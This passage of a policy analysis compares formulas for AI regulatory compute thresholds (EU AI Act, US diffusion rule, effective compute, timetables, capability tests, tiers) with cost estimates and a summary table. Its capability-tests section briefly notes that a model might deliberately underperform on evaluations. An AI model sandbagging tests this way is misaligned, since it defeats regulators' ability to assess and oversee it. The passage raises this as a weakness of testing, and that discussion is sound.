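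The United States briefly had a rule with a similar formula. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* calls the compute threshold in the January 2025 export-control framework "adjustable". The framework did not restrict exports of published open-weight models, but it could restrict models built by training them further. According to *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's briefing, the cutoff for this extra training was either 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. The cutoff would therefore rise above 2.5 × 10^25 only once that model had used more than 10^26 operations.

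The framework also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if training them took more than 10^26 operations. The exemption therefore grew as better open-weight models came out. The framework lasted only four months, so there is little evidence of how its formulas would have worked.

### A constant cost

A legislature that mainly wanted to protect small firms could keep the cost of reaching the threshold constant:

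threshold = target cost ÷ rent per GPU-hour × FLOP per GPU-hour

A threshold could be set as a training cost in dollars instead of a fixed amount of compute, as in SB 1047's $100 million condition. For the EU, a natural target would be $10.6 million, the typical cost of 10^25 FLOP in early 2023.

In October 2026, that sum would have bought 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the $2.74 an hour that EconoTimes reports for completed H100 rentals, but only 8.6 × 10^24 at the median advertised rate of $3.53. DeepSeek's V4-Pro used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training, which is between the two, so the choice of price index could determine whether the rules covered it.

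The law would also have to specify a chip. At the B200's spot price of $8.77 on 20 October, $10.6 million bought just 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Officials would have to update the reference chip as newer chips replaced the H100, much as statisticians update the basket of goods in a consumer price index.

Even a well-chosen index would move the threshold for reasons unrelated to safety. Contract rents in October 2025 implied a threshold of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It would have fallen by almost 40% in a year because customers competing for scarce chips pushed up rents. A developer that planned a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP while rents were low might have started it after the threshold had dropped below that level.

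A yearly average of rents would smooth out short-term changes, but the threshold would adjust late to a glut. A rule that the threshold could only rise would spare developers from sudden new duties, but one year of low rents would then raise it permanently.

If compute rental prices fell by three quarters, a constant-cost threshold would quadruple to about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a startup with $5 million would still be exempt. Anyone training a new model with as much compute as GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 405B would also be exempt.

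If the largest training run grew tenfold while compute rental prices stayed the same, this threshold would not move. It therefore wouldn't keep the regulator's workload steady, since more models have been passing 10^25 FLOP mainly because budgets have grown.

### A constant level of capability

A law could set its threshold in effective compute, which counts better methods as extra operations. The EU could, for example, choose the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP with the methods of December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the AI Act. As methods improved, a model would then reach the threshold with fewer actual operations.

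If methods have become three times as efficient each year since then, the threshold in December 2026 would be about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost roughly $350,000 to reach at October's rental prices. With twofold yearly progress, it would be 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP and cost $1.2 million to reach. With tenfold progress, it would be 10^22 FLOP and cost $9,500. All three rates are within the range of published estimates, so the threshold could vary by a factor of 125 depending on which one the regulator believed.

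Heim and Koessler write that better data alone wouldn't settle the number, because effective compute depends on a measure of performance and researchers don't agree on which to use. A model's loss is a poor guide to its practical effects. Benchmark scores are a better guide but are harder to predict. Researchers also disagree about when to test a model, since fine-tuning or better prompts can greatly improve its score with little extra compute.

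A developer also can't measure effective compute until it has trained the model, so duties would start later than with a count of operations. A regulator might need details of the developer's methods to check the figure, and publishing the figure could reveal how far the company's algorithms had advanced. Heim and Koessler think a standard set of benchmarks could eventually make effective compute a common measure of AI performance, as GDP per capita is for economies. For now, they advise regulators not to use it, though companies can use it internally to decide when a model is due for safety tests.

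A regulator could approximate the same idea by lowering an ordinary compute threshold every year. This would also cover many old models trained with inefficient methods, and Erben and colleagues note that the law might need to exclude models developed before a certain date. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort and rely on other rules for capabilities that have spread to smaller models. They also ask whether enforcement authorities could fund their own experiments to measure algorithmic progress, since most researchers can't afford them at frontier scale.

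*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a less ambitious method. The threshold would still be a number of operations, but regulators would recalibrate it with capability tests and have the power to revise it quickly. If models trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP began to show abilities that had once required 10^25, regulators would have grounds to lower the threshold. They would not need to estimate a general rate of progress, but they would need to test models below the current threshold to know that it had become too high.

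Neither of the two market changes would affect an effective-compute threshold, which would stay at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP on the threefold estimate. If rents dropped by three quarters, the cost of reaching it would fall to about $90,000.

### A timetable

The law could instead set out increases to the threshold in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10^26 threshold as intended to rise so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. The California, New York and Illinois statutes do not raise it automatically.

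Erben and colleagues come closest to a timetable. They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and then increasing it in line with the fourfold to fivefold yearly growth in training compute. With a review every six months, the regulator would allow for a doubling each time. Suppose the Commission had moved to 10^26 in mid-2025 and then doubled the threshold every six months:

| Date | Threshold | Cost at October 2026 rent |
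|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 10^26 | $95 million |
| End of 2025 | 2 × 10^26 | $190 million |
| Mid-2026 | 4 × 10^26 | $380 million |
| End of 2026 | 8 × 10^26 | $760 million |

On this timetable, the threshold would by now be higher than the largest public estimate of any model's training compute. Either companies have trained much larger models without disclosing the compute, or the threshold would have risen faster than the compute used to train the largest models. A regulator with access to confidential figures could tell which, but a timetable written into law would keep raising the threshold in either case.

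Erben and colleagues oppose automatic increases, partly for this reason. They would have a permanent expert body assess the threshold continuously and publish a range of likely future values. The range wouldn't be binding, but developers could plan around it because training usually takes two to six months. A binding timetable would give developers more certainty and wouldn't depend on a price index or a competitor's secrets.

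A threshold that rises on a timetable doesn't respond to events. If rents fell by three quarters, the end-of-2026 threshold would still be 8 × 10^26 FLOP, but reaching it would cost $190 million. If the largest run suddenly grew tenfold, a threshold that rose fourfold a year would take about 20 months to rise as much.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes requiring regular updates to both thresholds and the standards for counting compute. A law could set a deadline for updating its threshold by making the number expire, for example after two years. Lawmakers would then have to reconsider the number, but they would not be committed to a particular increase.

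If the duties lapsed along with the threshold when lawmakers missed the deadline, companies that opposed the duties would only need to delay the vote. The law could avoid this by switching to a default formula, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, until lawmakers agreed on a new number.

### Capability tests as the trigger

If compute served only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, the safeguards a model needed would depend on its test results. The developer of a model above the threshold might still have to take some precautions, such as tighter security, until the results showed whether they were necessary.

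*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that researchers disagree about compute thresholds. Some support them if regulators design them well, others reject them as poor proxies for risk, and a third group would combine them with more direct measures of risk. The paper suggests that a rule based on both compute and evaluation results might improve on either alone.

A capability test needs a passing score, which can be fixed or relative to the best models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a relative one, defining frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition would cover an efficient model like DeepSeek's R1 if it scored well enough, whatever its training compute.

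To meet this definition, a model must do at least as well as the best model of a year earlier, so the number that qualify depends on the pace of progress. Many models qualify when progress is fast, because the best model of a year earlier is far below the current best. If progress slows, a model has to be nearly as good as the leader, and Brundage and colleagues warn that very few might be covered. They also point out that a specialised model could be dangerous despite poor general scores, and suggest that such models could have separate thresholds.

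The revoked US Executive Order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. This was a thousandth of the general threshold. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether this kind of threshold makes sense, because the link between compute and ability is less well established in biology and many developers can afford the training.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a worked example of another capability trigger, intended to detect AI that automates AI research. The trigger is reached when a company's models improve at five times the baseline rate on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored four and a half months earlier. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.66 times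 the baseline. Mythos would have needed a score of about 175 to reach the trigger.

These scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses different benchmarks from Epoch AI's, so they can't be compared with public scores. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also had to read them from a chart. A law based on such an index would need someone other than the developer to choose the benchmarks and run the tests.

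*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) would use similar measurements to tighten the rules during surges in capability and relax them in calmer periods. The proposal is modeled on Basel III, the international banking standards that make banks build up extra capital when lending grows quickly. Such a threshold would be harder for companies to predict, so they would have more trouble gaming it by timing their releases, but also more trouble planning around it. Tying the threshold to the largest run would do almost the opposite, exempting more models just as the leaders were advancing fastest.

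Capability tests have weaknesses too. Heim and Koessler explain that evaluators can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, since a different prompt might bring it out. Companies can choose favourable tests, and a model might deliberately underperform. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects tests as the main trigger because they can't cover every risk from an advanced model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that lawmakers often prefer thresholds based on compute, revenue or spending because these are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

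If compute rents fell by three quarters, reaching the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, used here to trigger testing, would cost $2.4 million. More startups would have to test their models, but only those with worrying results would need stronger safeguards. If the largest training run grew tenfold, a fixed passing score would stay the same, while a relative score like Brundage and colleagues' would probably rise. In either case, a dangerous model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would still be exempt from testing.

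### Light duties at a low threshold, heavy duties at a high one

*Advanced AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn for the think tank International Center for Future Generations, proposes adding a higher tier to the EU's rules. The current duties would still apply above 10^25 FLOP. Above 10^26, the law would presume that a model posed "severe systemic risk" unless the developer had carried out a proper risk assessment before training it.

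Juijn was particularly concerned that a company could train a very large model for research without telling the Commission, and that someone could steal it before release. The possible duties he lists for the new tier therefore begin before or during training:

- an outside evaluation of the security of the developer and its cloud provider;
- an outside evaluation of whether the developer's methods for making the model behave as intended are good enough for its expected abilities;
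- checks by the AI Office on the developer's premises while training is under way.

The Commission could also place a smaller model in the top tier if that model was as capable as the first generation of models trained with 10^26 FLOP. The Commission could raise the threshold if algorithms improved slowly and society became better at coping with very capable models.

At October's rent, it costs $9.5 million to reach Juijn's lower tier and $95 million to reach the upper one. If rent fell by three quarters, these costs would drop to $2.4 million and $24 million. Many more startups could then reach the lower tier, but the heaviest duties would still apply only to developers that spent tens of millions of dollars on a run. Juijn expected the upper tier to cover only a handful of companies, because reaching it would take a cluster of about 30,000 H100s worth more than $500 million. That cluster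 has nearly twice as many chips as a 90-day run would need at the utilisation assumed here.

If the largest training run grew tenfold, neither threshold would move, and more and more models would enter the upper tier. Lawmakers could avoid this by tying only the upper threshold to the largest run. The heaviest duties would then not apply to new models below that threshold, but the other duties still would.

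Juijn's lower tier contains all the EU's current duties for systemic-risk models, so it isn't especially light. The US state laws have lighter duties but start at 10^26 FLOP, so a developer that operates in both places reaches the EU's heavier rules first. For tiers to protect small firms, the EU would have to reduce the duties between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, for example to notification, testing and incident reports.

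### The rule depends on the aim

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between the quality that should attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. The proposals differ mainly in which quality they target. Tying the threshold to the largest training run best keeps regulators' workload stable, while setting it at a constant training cost protects small firms. A threshold based on effective compute tracks a fixed level of danger, insofar as danger depends on capability.

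These aims conflict. If compute rents fell by three quarters, a startup with $5 million to spend on compute could train a model with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount estimated for the original GPT-4. With the methods of late 2026, that model should be far more capable than GPT-4 was.

A threshold at a tenth of the largest known run would exempt the startup, as would a constant-cost threshold or the timetable. The exemption would help the startup and a regulator with few staff, but nobody outside the company would have to check a model more powerful than those that worried lawmakers in 2023. An effective-compute threshold would cover the startup's model, but also hundreds of others, many of them from small developers.

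No single formula can resolve this, because one threshold can't rise with the frontier, fall as methods improve and follow rents all at once.

A combination of rules would do better. A fixed, fairly low threshold could require developers to register and test their models. Developers could face heavier duties if their model did badly in the tests or used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run. In the example, the startup would have to pay for an evaluation but would face no further duties unless the results were worrying. The regulator would still have more test results to review as compute became cheaper, and would need another way to find dangerous models below the fixed threshold.

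The table compares the options using H100 rents and public compute estimates. The effective-compute row assumes threefold progress each year, and the constant-cost row uses transaction rents.

| Rule | Threshold in late 2026, with cost | If rents fall by three quarters | If the largest run grows tenfold | Aim it serves best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, as in the EU | 10^25 ($9.5 million) | 10^25 ($2.4 million) | 10^25 ($9.5 million) | Predictability |
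| A tenth of the largest known run | 5 × 10^25 ($48 million) | 5 × 10^25 ($12 million) | 5 × 10^26 ($476 million) | Stable workload |
| Constant cost | 1.1 × 10^25 ($10.6 million) | 4.5 × 10^25 ($10.6 million) | 1.1 × 10^25 ($10.6 million) | Sparing small firms |
| Effective compute | 3.7 × 10^23 ($350,000) | 3.7 × 10^23 ($90,000) | 3.7 × 10^23 ($350,000) | Fixed level of danger |
| Timetable: 10^26 in mid-2025, doubling every six months | 8 × 10^26 ($760 million) | 8 × 10^26 ($190 million) | 8 × 10^26 ($760 million) | Stable workload, if the growth forecast is right |
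| Capability tests for models above 10^25 | 10^25 to require testing ($9.5 million) | 10^25 ($2.4 million) | 10^25 ($9.5 million) | Fixed level of danger, among models tested |
| Two fixed tiers | 10^25 and 10^26 ($9.5 million and $95 million) | 10^25 and 10^26 ($2.4 million and $24 million) | 10^25 and 10^26 ($9.5 million and $95 million) | Sparing small firms the heaviest duties |
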